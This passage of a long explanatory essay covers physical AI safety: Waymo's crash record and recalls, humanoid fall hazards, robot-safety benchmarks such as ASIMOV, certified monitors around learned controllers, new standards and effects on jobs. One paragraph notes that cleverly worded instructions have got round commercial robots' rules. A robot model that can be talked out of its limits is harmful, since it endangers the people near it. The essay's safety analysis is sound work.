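Even 275 million miles may not be enough, for two other reasons. The rate of 1.09 covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, including motorcycles. If human drivers cause fewer deaths per mile on the city streets where Waymo mostly drives, the company would need more miles to show that it does better. The software also keeps changing. Strictly speaking, miles driven by an old version don't prove how safe a new one is, but a company that restarted the count with every update might never reach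 the total. Waymo combines the miles from all versions, which is reasonable if updates mostly make the cars better.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company can measure its injury rate much sooner than its death rate. A car would need only about four million injury-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is lower than that of human drivers.

### Waymo's crash record

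Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would probably have had over the same distance in the same places. The first two rows below are calculated from its published percentages.

| Crashes, through June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
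| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo's figures come from the crash reports that NHTSA requires of every driverless-car operator, which include even minor damage. The human figures come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo's researchers weight the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raise the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. They count every crash, whoever was at fault. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

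The reduction is too large to be explained by chance. With only three serious crashes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, but even 85% is a large improvement. The correction for unreported crashes doesn't explain the result either, because Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes without that correction.

The size of the reduction depends more on San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected if humans had driven the same miles. Human drivers' injury crash rate is over three times as high there as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar. Leaving out San Francisco lowers the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 73%. In Los Angeles alone, the reduction is 65%.

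Waymo's human benchmark includes people who drive drunk, tired or in old cars. This is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes today's streets safer, but it doesn't show that a Waymo car drives better than a careful, sober person. Old cars seem to explain little of Waymo's advantage, though. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

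The method also misses some of the harm a stationary car can do. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. If a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, or the robotaxi delays an ambulance, the method doesn't count that against Waymo. Rear-end crashes, where the reduction is smallest, make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Sudden or unexpected stops might be one reason, but the published totals don't show which vehicle was in front.

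The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, agrees that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. But it warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that the federal and Californian crash databases make such comparisons difficult, because companies have to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. Waymo's good record is therefore not evidence about driverless cars in general.

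### Recalls and investigations in 2026

The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where regulators found some of Waymo's most serious recent problems. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding traffic back. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to the public and banned it. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions in the construction zones. It also stopped using freeways in its other markets.

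Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, so the first attempt to fix the problem hadn't worked.

Waymo then filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Such recalls usually involve a software update rather than a visit to a garage. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871 vehicles and says Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

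A longer-running problem is that Waymo's cars have sometimes driven past school buses with flashing red lights, for which American drivers must stop. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had finished updating its cars in November 2025. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations had happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA had opened another investigation in January, after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

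Violations like these can give early warning of danger in rare situations, before anyone is harmed. Most of the incidents involved no collision, so they hardly affect crash rates, which show how a car has done in common situations. But a car that drives through a construction site could kill several workers at once. The violations don't cancel out the crash record, since people also pass school buses and drive into roadworks, and none of the reports gives a human rate for comparison.

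A fault in shared software can also affect far more cars than one driver's bad habit. Every car running that version may make the same mistake in the same situation, so the risk grows with the fleet. One good update can correct thousands of cars overnight, but the school bus case shows that a company can update every car and still not solve the problem.

### Why deaths per hour and failures per hour don't match

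Road deaths are measured per mile, and failures of factory safety functions are measured per hour. At 30 mph, a car takes about 3.3 million hours to cover 100 million miles, so a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3.3 deaths in 10 million hours. Level d allows a safety function between one and ten dangerous failures in 10 million hours. The similar figures might suggest that a factory accepts about the same risk as a road.

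That would be a mistake, because one figure counts deaths and the other counts faults. A broken light curtain hurts nobody until a person relies on it. In simplified form,

deaths per hour = dangerous failures per hour × chance that each failure leads to someone being struck × chance that the blow is fatal.

Suppose a robot's safety function fails 3.3 times in 10 million hours. If one failure in ten leads to the robot striking someone before an inspector finds the fault, and one strike in ten is fatal, there would be 3.3 deaths per billion hours, a hundredth of the road figure. Both fractions depend on the workplace. If people enter the robot's cell twice a year and inspectors test the gate every week, very few failures will hurt anyone. But if workers walk through the light curtain every few minutes, the first person through after a failure may be in danger.

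The road figure already reflects how often people were near cars, how often drivers made mistakes and how many victims died, so it needs no such multiplication.

The calculation can also make a factory look safer than it is, because it covers only deaths caused by a failed safety function. People also die when somebody has bypassed the guard or never installed one. A fairer comparison would use actual deaths on both sides. If, for illustration, Layne's 1.6 American deaths a year came from 200,000 robots that each ran for 4,000 hours a year, the rate would be two deaths per billion hours, about 1/160 of the road figure. As before, counting the robots' hours understates the risk to technicians.

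### Mistakes that a robot can put right

Some robotics researchers think robots that handle objects can spread faster than driverless cars did. Google began its driverless-car project in 2009, and the cars took well over a decade to reach the public. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, why robots wouldn't take as long.

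Levine gave two kinds of reason, one of which was timing. Software for recognising objects and scenes generalises far better than it did in 2009, and language models have some common sense. A model can predict what might happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign without first learning from a fall. Levine acknowledged that these advances favour starting in 2025 over starting in 2009, but do not favour handling objects over driving.

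The other reason was that driving mistakes can do more harm. Parents wouldn't let a child learn to drive alone, but many would let one wash the dishes, even though dishes break. A robot that folds a shirt badly can try again and finish the job, and the recording of the mistake and the correction can help train the next model. A driver who makes a serious mistake often can't correct it. Levine therefore expects companies to start robots on narrow jobs with people nearby to help, and to widen the range of jobs as the robots learn. His median estimate was that a robot that could run a household by itself was five years away.

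Rough figures support the argument. A warehouse arm that is 99.9% reliable makes a mistake about once every two hours. If a worker paid $30 an hour takes a minute to fix it, each mistake costs 50 cents. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, or nearly 9,000 hours at 30 mph. A driverless car has to do at least as well before it makes the streets safer. The arm can be useful when it is far less reliable, and in a year of 4,000 hours it will make about 2,000 mistakes that can be used to improve it.

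Levine overstates the contrast, because many driving mistakes also do little harm. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Companies can learn from these collisions, from near misses and from simulated crashes. Physical Intelligence also sells robot models, so Levine has a commercial interest in the answer. But in the company's experiments, a model did improve after training on failed attempts, which is an important part of his case.

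Levine concedes that some handling jobs are critical to safety. The advantage over driving shrinks or disappears in these jobs, and lifting is the simplest example. A 20-kilogram crate that falls from a five-metre shelf lands with nearly 1,000 joules, a hundred times the energy of the light arm in the table. A half-tonne engine dropped from two metres lands with about as much energy as a two-tonne car travelling at 11 km/h. Picking the crate up again doesn't undo an injury to someone underneath. A robot lifting loads like these needs an area that people can't enter, however well its model recovers from errors.

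Stopping may also be unsafe in hot or toxic processes. If a robot halts while pouring molten metal, the metal may keep flowing. If it halts halfway through adding chemicals to a reactor, the mixture may keep heating up. Engineers then need a separate system that can tip the ladle back or cool the reactor, and they have to prove that it works without the robot. They can often build one because they know in advance which process might go wrong, so they are still better off than the designer of a driverless car. But they can't let the robot learn by trial and error.

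Production errors can also hurt people who never go near the factory. Suppose a robot arm tightens 500 bolts an hour for 4,000 hours a year and gets 99.9% of them right. It leaves 2,000 loose, and if inspectors catch 99% of those, 20 reach customers. A loose bolt hardly matters in a bookcase, but it might kill someone if it holds a car's brakes. A fence around the arm can't prevent that, because the defect ships with the product.

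Hidden errors also weaken Levine's argument about learning. He told Patel that robots have an advantage over chatbots because a badly folded shirt is obvious, while someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never know it. But a loose bolt inside a gearbox can go unnoticed too. The robot can't correct a fault that its sensors don't detect, and the recording will enter the training data as a success. His argument is therefore strongest where errors are visible and are cheap and quick to repair, as in laundry and most parcel sorting. Employers can make it apply to other work by measuring the result, for example with a tool that records how tightly it turned each bolt.

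Driverless cars also have a clear advantage over learned factory robots because the public can check their safety record. At 30 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about nine million hours of driving among strangers, and outsiders can compare its reported crashes with those of human drivers. Agility's Digit robots have worked 65,000 hours, less than a hundredth as many. American employers don't have to report which of their robots run on learned models or how often a robot nearly hits somebody. The argument that learned factory robots are safe still depends mainly on the fences around them, and an employer who wanted to remove the fences would have no record like Waymo's to rely on.

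## What changes when factory robots learn, walk and work among people

Makers of humanoid robots want them to work outside safety cages. The main appeal of a humanoid is that it can work in buildings designed for people, and it is worth much less if the people have to leave. Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X are lining up orders for robots meant to work beside staff, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. Koetsier expects the first to leave their cages within 18 months and says the safety standards are far from ready.

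The fence is only part of what protects factory workers from an ordinary robot arm. The arm is also bolted in place, does no harm when it stands still, and has a safety circuit simple enough to check. Robots that walk and learn lose some of these advantages, even in a building the employer completely controls.

### Why a humanoid has no simple off switch

A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a safety circuit cuts the power, as it would for a factory arm, the robot falls over. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases 70 × 9.8 × 0.9, or about 620 joules. That is about 60 times the energy of a light factory arm in motion, and nearly 400 times the 1.6 joules that engineers allowed for contact with a person's torso in the shared workspace described earlier. Only part of that energy would go into anyone the robot landed on,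 but that part could still exceed the limit. If the robot toppled like a stiff pole 1.8 metres long, its head would land at about 7 metres a second.

People would also have to stay further away. In the earlier example, a person and a robot walking towards each other had to be at least 0.89 metres apart for the robot to stop in time. Suppose the safety system cuts a humanoid's power after the same 0.1 seconds, and the robot takes a second to fall. The person walks 1.76 metres in that time, the robot covers 0.1 metres before it loses power, and its head can land 1.8 metres from its feet. They would need to be about 3.7 metres apart, not counting the robot's forward momentum.

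Engineers can avoid the fall by leaving the power on so that the robot can stop walking and keep its balance, or crouch or sit before switching off. If it fell from a crouch with its centre of mass 0.3 metres up, it would release only about 200 joules. But the robot then depends on its balance software to reach a safe state, so a fault in that software becomes a dangerous failure, whereas a factory arm's safety circuit works independently of the arm's program. In Figure's newer robots, a trained network does the balancing.

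Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for autonomous robots in advance, so that withdrawing permission to operate triggers the right response. A humanoid carrying a crate down a ramp, for example, might need to put down the crate, walk to level ground and sit, and it can fail at this. Many employers could avoid the problem by buying a robot with a wide, wheeled base that stays upright without power.

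### A danger zone that moves

A fixed robot arm with a two-metre reach endangers a circle of about 13 square metres, which is easy to fence. A robot with the same reach that walks up and down a 50-metre aisle can strike someone anywhere in about 213 square metres, although it endangers only about 13 square metres at any moment. The employer can close the whole aisle, which wastes most of the space, or rely on the robot's onboard sensors.

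Protecting people with sensors on a robot is harder than with a light curtain. A box in the robot's arms can hide a person from its cameras. A bigger problem is that a robot that handles objects has to get close to things and touch them, so its safety system can't stop it whenever something is near. The system has to distinguish the box the robot is reaching for from the hand of a worker reaching for the same box. A fixed arm avoids much of this difficulty because engineers know where the parts will be and can keep people away from those positions.

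The risk assessment also has to cover more when a robot can move around. A fixed arm can crush someone only against the walls beside it, but a walking robot could do so against any wall it passes, and it may also encounter stairs, open drains and half-loaded shelves.

### Why testing can't certify a learned controller

Engineers show that a safety function meets performance level d by adding up the known failure rates of its parts. They can't do this for a network with four billion parameters, because the parameters don't have failure rates and nobody can predict from them what the robot will do in a new situation. Engineers could instead test the robot by running it, but showing level d this way would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure.

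Agility's robots had worked 65,000 hours by September 2026. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, this would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once in about 22,000 hours, which is level a, the lowest of the five. A new version of the model would need new evidence, and a new building might too, because a controller that works under one set of lights can fail under another.

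Driverless-car companies faced the same problem, and Waymo got past much of it by driving hundreds of millions of miles. Robot makers have much less operating experience. Koetsier quotes Erikk Cass, of the data company iMerit, as saying that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems that turn each failure into training data. iMerit works in that business, so it has an interest in the estimate, but the gap in operating hours also suggests that humanoids are well behind.

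### Gentle movements that do harm

Limits on force and speed protect people from being hit, but not from a robot that slowly pours bleach into a bucket of acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. Researchers call the ability to avoid such acts semantic safety, because the danger comes from what the objects are and what the act means. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of leaving a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy, but nobody could list all such cases in advance.

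Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test whether AI models recognise these dangers. They also had a model write rules of behaviour, a "constitution", from examples of things going wrong, and put the rules in the prompt of the model that judged each instruction. With the best set of rules, the model's judgments of what was undesirable matched people's 84.3% of the time. The generated rules did better than rules written by people, which suggests that many examples of accidents are more useful here than a few wise principles.

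*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder second version, ASIMOV-2.0. The researchers started with injury reports from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. They used AI models to turn these into written scenarios and short videos, then asked people to supply the correct answers. In a separate test with still images, a model received a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load, and had to point only at objects the robot could safely handle.

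| What the model had to do | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct, average of the top three models |
| Recognise whether the risk was severe | The same | 88.7% correct, average of the top three |
| Say whether an action would raise or lower the risk | The same | 74% correct for top models |
| Say how severe the injury would be after the action | The same | 66% correct for top models |
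| Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | 287 videos | Within half a second in 56% of videos, for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only at objects the rule allowed | 164 images | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models did well on danger in general but much less well on what a particular robot should do. They also did worse with video, which robots have to work from, than with text. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower on video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average. If it was late by that much, a person and a robot walking towards each other would be nearly two metres closer together.

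These results come from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Jindal and colleagues already gave one of Google's robot models extra training on only 200 images, after which it broke fewer rules than any of the major models. The scenarios are also deliberately close to the limit of what is safe, so a robot would make such errors in fewer than a quarter of its ordinary decisions. But the models are still far less reliable than a certified safety function has to be. A robot that makes one safety judgement an hour and gets 99.9% of them right makes a mistake every 1,000 hours on average. Even if only one mistake in a hundred were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be ten times the maximum that level d allows.

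ASIMOV-Agentic, the newest version of Google's ASIMOV benchmark, tests whether a model can supervise a robot as it works. Google DeepMind's *Evals* says the benchmark measures whether the model refuses tasks that break the robot's operating limits and triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close. The model should also keep the robot's movement controller from attempting tasks it probably can't do, and ask a person for help when an instruction is unclear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the benchmark in July along with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a supervising model that Google calls its safest robotics model to date.

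*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work automatically once the area was clear. The halt is useful, but the automatic restart departs from the factory practice of resetting by hand. It is risky because a sensor may no longer detect a person who is still there. A similar failure led Cruise's robotaxi to move off after a collision with the pedestrian still underneath it.

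Google forbids customers from using ER 2 for safety-critical work, including anything where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Read literally, that would rule out most jobs for a 70-kilogram robot near people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the feature that stops a robot when people enter its working area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, says that passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

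### A simple monitor around an uncertified controller

Most engineers leave the learned controller uncertified and add a separate, simpler monitor that is certified like any other safety function. The monitor has few parts and checks each movement the controller proposes against fixed limits on speed, force and area. If a movement would exceed a limit, the monitor reduces the movement or stops the robot. These checks don't depend on the robot's task, so engineers can replace the learned model every week without recertifying the monitor.

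A walking robot's speed is easier to limit than its location. Sensors in the joints can measure speed reliably, and a second, independent set can be used to check the first. To keep the robot inside an area, the monitor needs an accurate position for it, and position tracking can fail, as it did for the language models in Anthropic's office corridor. A locked door or a beam across the exit is more dependable.

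The monitor also reduces output. If a robot may move at full speed only when nobody is near, it gets less done the more often people are near. Agility's planned price for Digit works out at $20 for each hour of labour replaced if the robot works two shifts at human speed, so slowing down around people would raise that cost.

| Share of time someone is near | Cost if the robot slows to a quarter of its speed | Cost if it stops |
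|---|---|---|
| Never | $20 | $20 |
| 20% | $24 | $25 |
| 40% | $29 | $33 |
| 60% | $36 | $50 |

Compared with a worker who costs $30 an hour, the robot stops being worthwhile at around 40%. Safe robots therefore save the least money in the jobs where they would mix most closely with people, and employers will be tempted to raise the limits. Employers can also have robots and people work at different times, for example by letting the robots restock shelves at night.

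False alarms are more dangerous with a humanoid than with a factory arm, because a humanoid can fall when it is stopped. Its monitor should therefore slow the robot or make it crouch before cutting the power.

Limits on a robot's speed and force won't stop it from mixing bleach with the wrong chemical. But engineers can sometimes reduce a hazard that depends on what a substance is to something a simple device can check. A factory that keeps 50 chemicals has 1,225 possible pairs, few enough for a chemist to mark every dangerous one in a table. If the robot has to scan a barcode on both containers before a valve opens, ordinary software can look up the pair and block a dangerous one. This works only where somebody has foreseen the dangers and every container has a label, and neither is true of a kitchen.

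For the rest, makers rely on learned supervision on top of the certified monitor. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google's layers, from reasoning about whether an act is safe down to collision avoidance. Google DeepMind compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, none a perfect barrier alone. Adding layers helps only to the extent that the holes are in different places. If a controller and its supervisor each miss one hazard in ten and their misses are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same hazards, the supervisor adds nothing. Google builds both on its Gemini models, so they may well miss some of the same hazards, as would be true at any company that used one model for everything.

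Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise collision, argues in his 2025 book *Embodied AI Safety* that engineers should define safety as more than a low average rate of harm. In his view, a machine can do better than people on average and still be unacceptable, for example if it acts in ways that would be negligent in a person or shifts risk onto a vulnerable group. A warehouse that halved its injuries by using humanoids would fail to meet this standard if the robots kept bumping into the one employee who used a wheelchair. The certified monitor helps because its speed limit protects everyone near the robot, but it isn't enough, since negligence usually depends on what somebody did in the circumstances, which the monitor can't assess.

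### The dispute at Figure

There is little public evidence about how often humanoids hurt people, partly because most have worked in controlled areas or at exhibitions. The best-known dispute so far began with a dismissal rather than an injury.

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Gruendel says Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct written complaints about safety. He had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Newsio, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, 2025). The complaint says the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force to do this in tests (Mike Kalil, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*). Gruendel also accuses Figure of dismissing several proposals to reduce the risk because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly (Bloomberg Law,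 *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025).

Figure answered that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the allegations were false.

The allegation about force is the less surprising part, since many factory arms could fracture a skull, and so could a falling humanoid with no motors. It matters more whether Figure limits the force when people are near and how it checks that the limit works. A court can decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel without answering those questions. They became more pressing in September 2026, when Figure sent its robots into 30 rented homes. Figure counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety, but the 56% completion rate doesn't show how many trials failed for that reason.

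### One flaw in a whole fleet

Robots that share software can all fail at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 humanoids, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous fault on any day. If the faults are unrelated, the company can expect about one a day, and a day with ten or more about once in 25,000 years. If the faults come from one flaw in the shared software, nothing may happen for three years, and then all 1,000 robots fail on the same morning. The average number of faults is the same in both cases, but no site has enough staff to handle all its robots failing at once.

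A flaw in network security has the same effect, except that an intruder can choose when it happens. Companies connect their robots to update the software and collect training data, and anyone who takes over that connection may reach every robot at once. If a robot takes instructions in ordinary language, a cleverly worded instruction can also get round its rules. Sermanet and colleagues note that researchers have already demonstrated this on commercial robots.

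Robots are better protected than office computers in one respect. If the monitor's limits sit in separate hardware that nobody can change over the network, an intruder can make a robot do the wrong job, but not at full speed next to a person. Companies can also send an update to a few robots first and wait before updating the rest. Stopping the whole fleet remotely is a less reliable remedy, because a command that cuts the power would make 1,000 humanoids fall wherever they were.

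Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social effects.

### The rules at the end of 2026

No published international standard covers the safety of balancing robots in factories. When ISO's members proposed one, they pointed out that ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, that ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of robots moving around, and that the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial use.

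The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Members still have to vote on later drafts before ISO can publish it. It covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover robots whose travel a person controls entirely, or the hazards of loads such as molten metal and acids. A separate second part is planned on installing the robots for a particular job.

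*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says the main difficulty is designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability. Until the standard is finished, makers have to argue from first principles that their robots are safe, and customers have no common way to compare those arguments.

A revised ISO standard for robots outside industry is in the final approval stage. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers personal and commercial uses and will replace the 2014 edition.

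The United States has adopted the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as a national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which therefore has the same gap for robots that walk. In September 2026, the trade association A3 filled part of the gap for mobile robots with a standard on what users must do in daily operation, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). These standards are voluntary, but OSHA can refer to them when judging whether an employer has met the general duty to keep a workplace safe.

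The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve by itself before they are sold, whereas makers of many other machines can assess their own. This requirement covers learned systems that perform a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people and stops the robot. It does not cover a learned controller inside a conventional certified monitor, because the controller performs no safety function. This gives makers another reason to choose the monitor design and to avoid calling their learned supervisors safety functions. It is less clear how the Regulation treats a network that the maker trains once and then freezes, since such a network no longer evolves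 in the ordinary sense.

In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* asked for the cybersecurity requirements to be postponed, partly because companies feared overlap with other new laws. The start date "has not moved", according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*.

The detailed requirements for AI will come later, however. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 removed machinery from the direct technical requirements of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks. For up to 18 months, a robot with a learned safety component will therefore have to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements without specific ones for AI. Manufacturers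 may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

### Which workplaces still resemble a fenced cell

Giving a factory robot a learned controller changes little if the robot stays behind a fence. The remaining danger is mostly to technicians and to people who buy badly made products. The difficulties add up as the robot starts to move around, balance and meet untrained people.

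| Setting | Who comes near | What happens if the power is cut | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned arm behind a fence | Technicians, with the power locked off | It stands still | Fenced cell |
| Wheeled robot in a closed warehouse area | Technicians | It stands still, perhaps in the way | Fenced cell |
| Humanoid among trained factory staff | Workers who know its limits | It falls | In between |
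| Humanoid in a shop or hospital | Anyone, including children and patients | It falls, perhaps onto someone | Public road |
| Humanoid in a home | A family, its visitors and its pets | It falls, perhaps down the stairs | Public road |

Homes and shops resemble roads in who is present and how much can happen, but the energy involved is much lower. The car in the earlier comparison carries about 300 times the energy of a falling humanoid. Home robots could therefore injure many people without killing nearly as many as cars do. Hazards of meaning are the exception because they can kill without a forceful impact, as when a gas tap left open kills a whole family.

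In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM points out that existing standards assume static, isolated machines and overlook untrained users. Untrained people already encounter humanoids in parks, shops and other public places, where the robots mainly greet people and perform. This work is less demanding than factory work, but a humanoid performing for children can fall on one of them with just as much force.

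## Risks beyond accidents: jobs, political power and control of AI

Fences and speed limits help prevent accidents, but robots that work as intended can still replace workers, guard a dictator or keep a data centre running without human staff. Some researchers think the effects on jobs, political power and human control of AI are the most important consequences of physical AI, though each of their arguments depends on at least one doubtful step.

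### No physical jobs to fall back on

The argument about jobs begins with AI taking over most office work. The people who did that work look for physical work such as driving, building or packing. Robots then learn to do those jobs too, for less than a person's wage. If no other work appears, most people can no longer earn a living.

Once employers can buy as many capable robots as they want, they won't pay a person much more than a robot costs for the same work. Agility's Digit would cost $20 per hour of labour replaced if it worked two shifts at human speed. The $30,000 robot that Binder imagines would cost about 70 cents an hour, before upkeep, if it worked nonstop for five years, and nobody in a rich country could live on that wage.

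The last step, that no other work appears, is the weakest. About a fifth of American working time goes to tasks that neither robots nor language models can do today, partly because many of these tasks depend on dealing with people. Families may keep paying for human teachers and carers, and would have more to spend on them if manufactured goods became very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that about 30 governments support, attributes much of the disagreement among economists to differing views on whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

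Even the first step is hard to find in national statistics. The report cites studies of Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and total employment. Other studies found that young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had lost jobs since late 2022, while employment among their older colleagues held steady or grew.

### What industrial robots did to American jobs

Earlier robots reduced employment in some places, though on a far smaller scale than the argument implies. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007, when the country gained about one industrial robot per thousand workers.

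An area might buy robots because its factories were booming or because they were in trouble, so simply comparing areas with more and fewer robots would be misleading. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries before robots spread and the rate at which the same 19 industries had adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using them. If 10% of an area's workers made cars and European carmakers had added 20 robots per thousand workers, carmaking would add two robots per thousand workers to that area's exposure.

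One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs in an area by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. Estimated national losses were about half as large, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. The national employment estimate equals about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or roughly 400,000 in total according to MIT Sloan. The national figures rely on a model of how areas trade with one another, so they are less certain than the local ones.

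Manufacturing lost the most jobs, but construction, shops and personal services in the same areas also lost some because local people had less to spend. This is bad news for anyone hoping to move into work that robots can't do, because that work can also shrink when its customers lose their wages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the most exposed areas had not already been declining between 1970 and 1990, and that the car industry alone didn't explain the result. Their method would still mislead if some other shock had hit the same industries in Europe and America, a possibility they examined and rejected. Their estimates have also changed since an earlier version, which put the employment effect between 0.18 and 0.34 points.

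Studies of other countries are more encouraging. Graetz and Michaels found that robots raised wages and productivity in the 17 countries they studied, but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014, but that job gains in services offset the loss. So robots need not reduce total employment where other employers are hiring.

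If each of the almost 38,500 industrial robots that American factories installed in 2025 eliminated 3.3 jobs, the total would be about 127,000 jobs, less than a tenth of 1% of American employment. But most industrial robots repeat fixed programs in a few industries. Their effect on employment is a poor guide to that of a machine that could do most physical work, because the workers it replaced would have far fewer other jobs to move to.

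### People directed by machines

Two Anthropic researchers have worried about the opposite problem, that robots might arrive too late. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, Trenton Bricken imagined AI that could do everything except physical work. People with earphones and cameras would carry out its instructions as "human meat robots". Sholto Douglas expected this stage to last about ten years and called it "a pretty terrible decade". People would have lost their office jobs, but without robots the economy couldn't yet build enough homes or make enough goods to compensate them.

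Patel, the host, replied that the average person might be better off, because a very productive AI would still need human hands, which would be scarce. The two-input model of thinking and physical work supports this reply. At σ = 0.5, unlimited thinking multiplies hourly pay for physical work by 4.7, even if every office worker moves into a physical job. But the model leaves out equipment, and if builders have to compete for excavators, the excavators' owners can keep most of the gain. Wages would then depend on how quickly companies could make more equipment.

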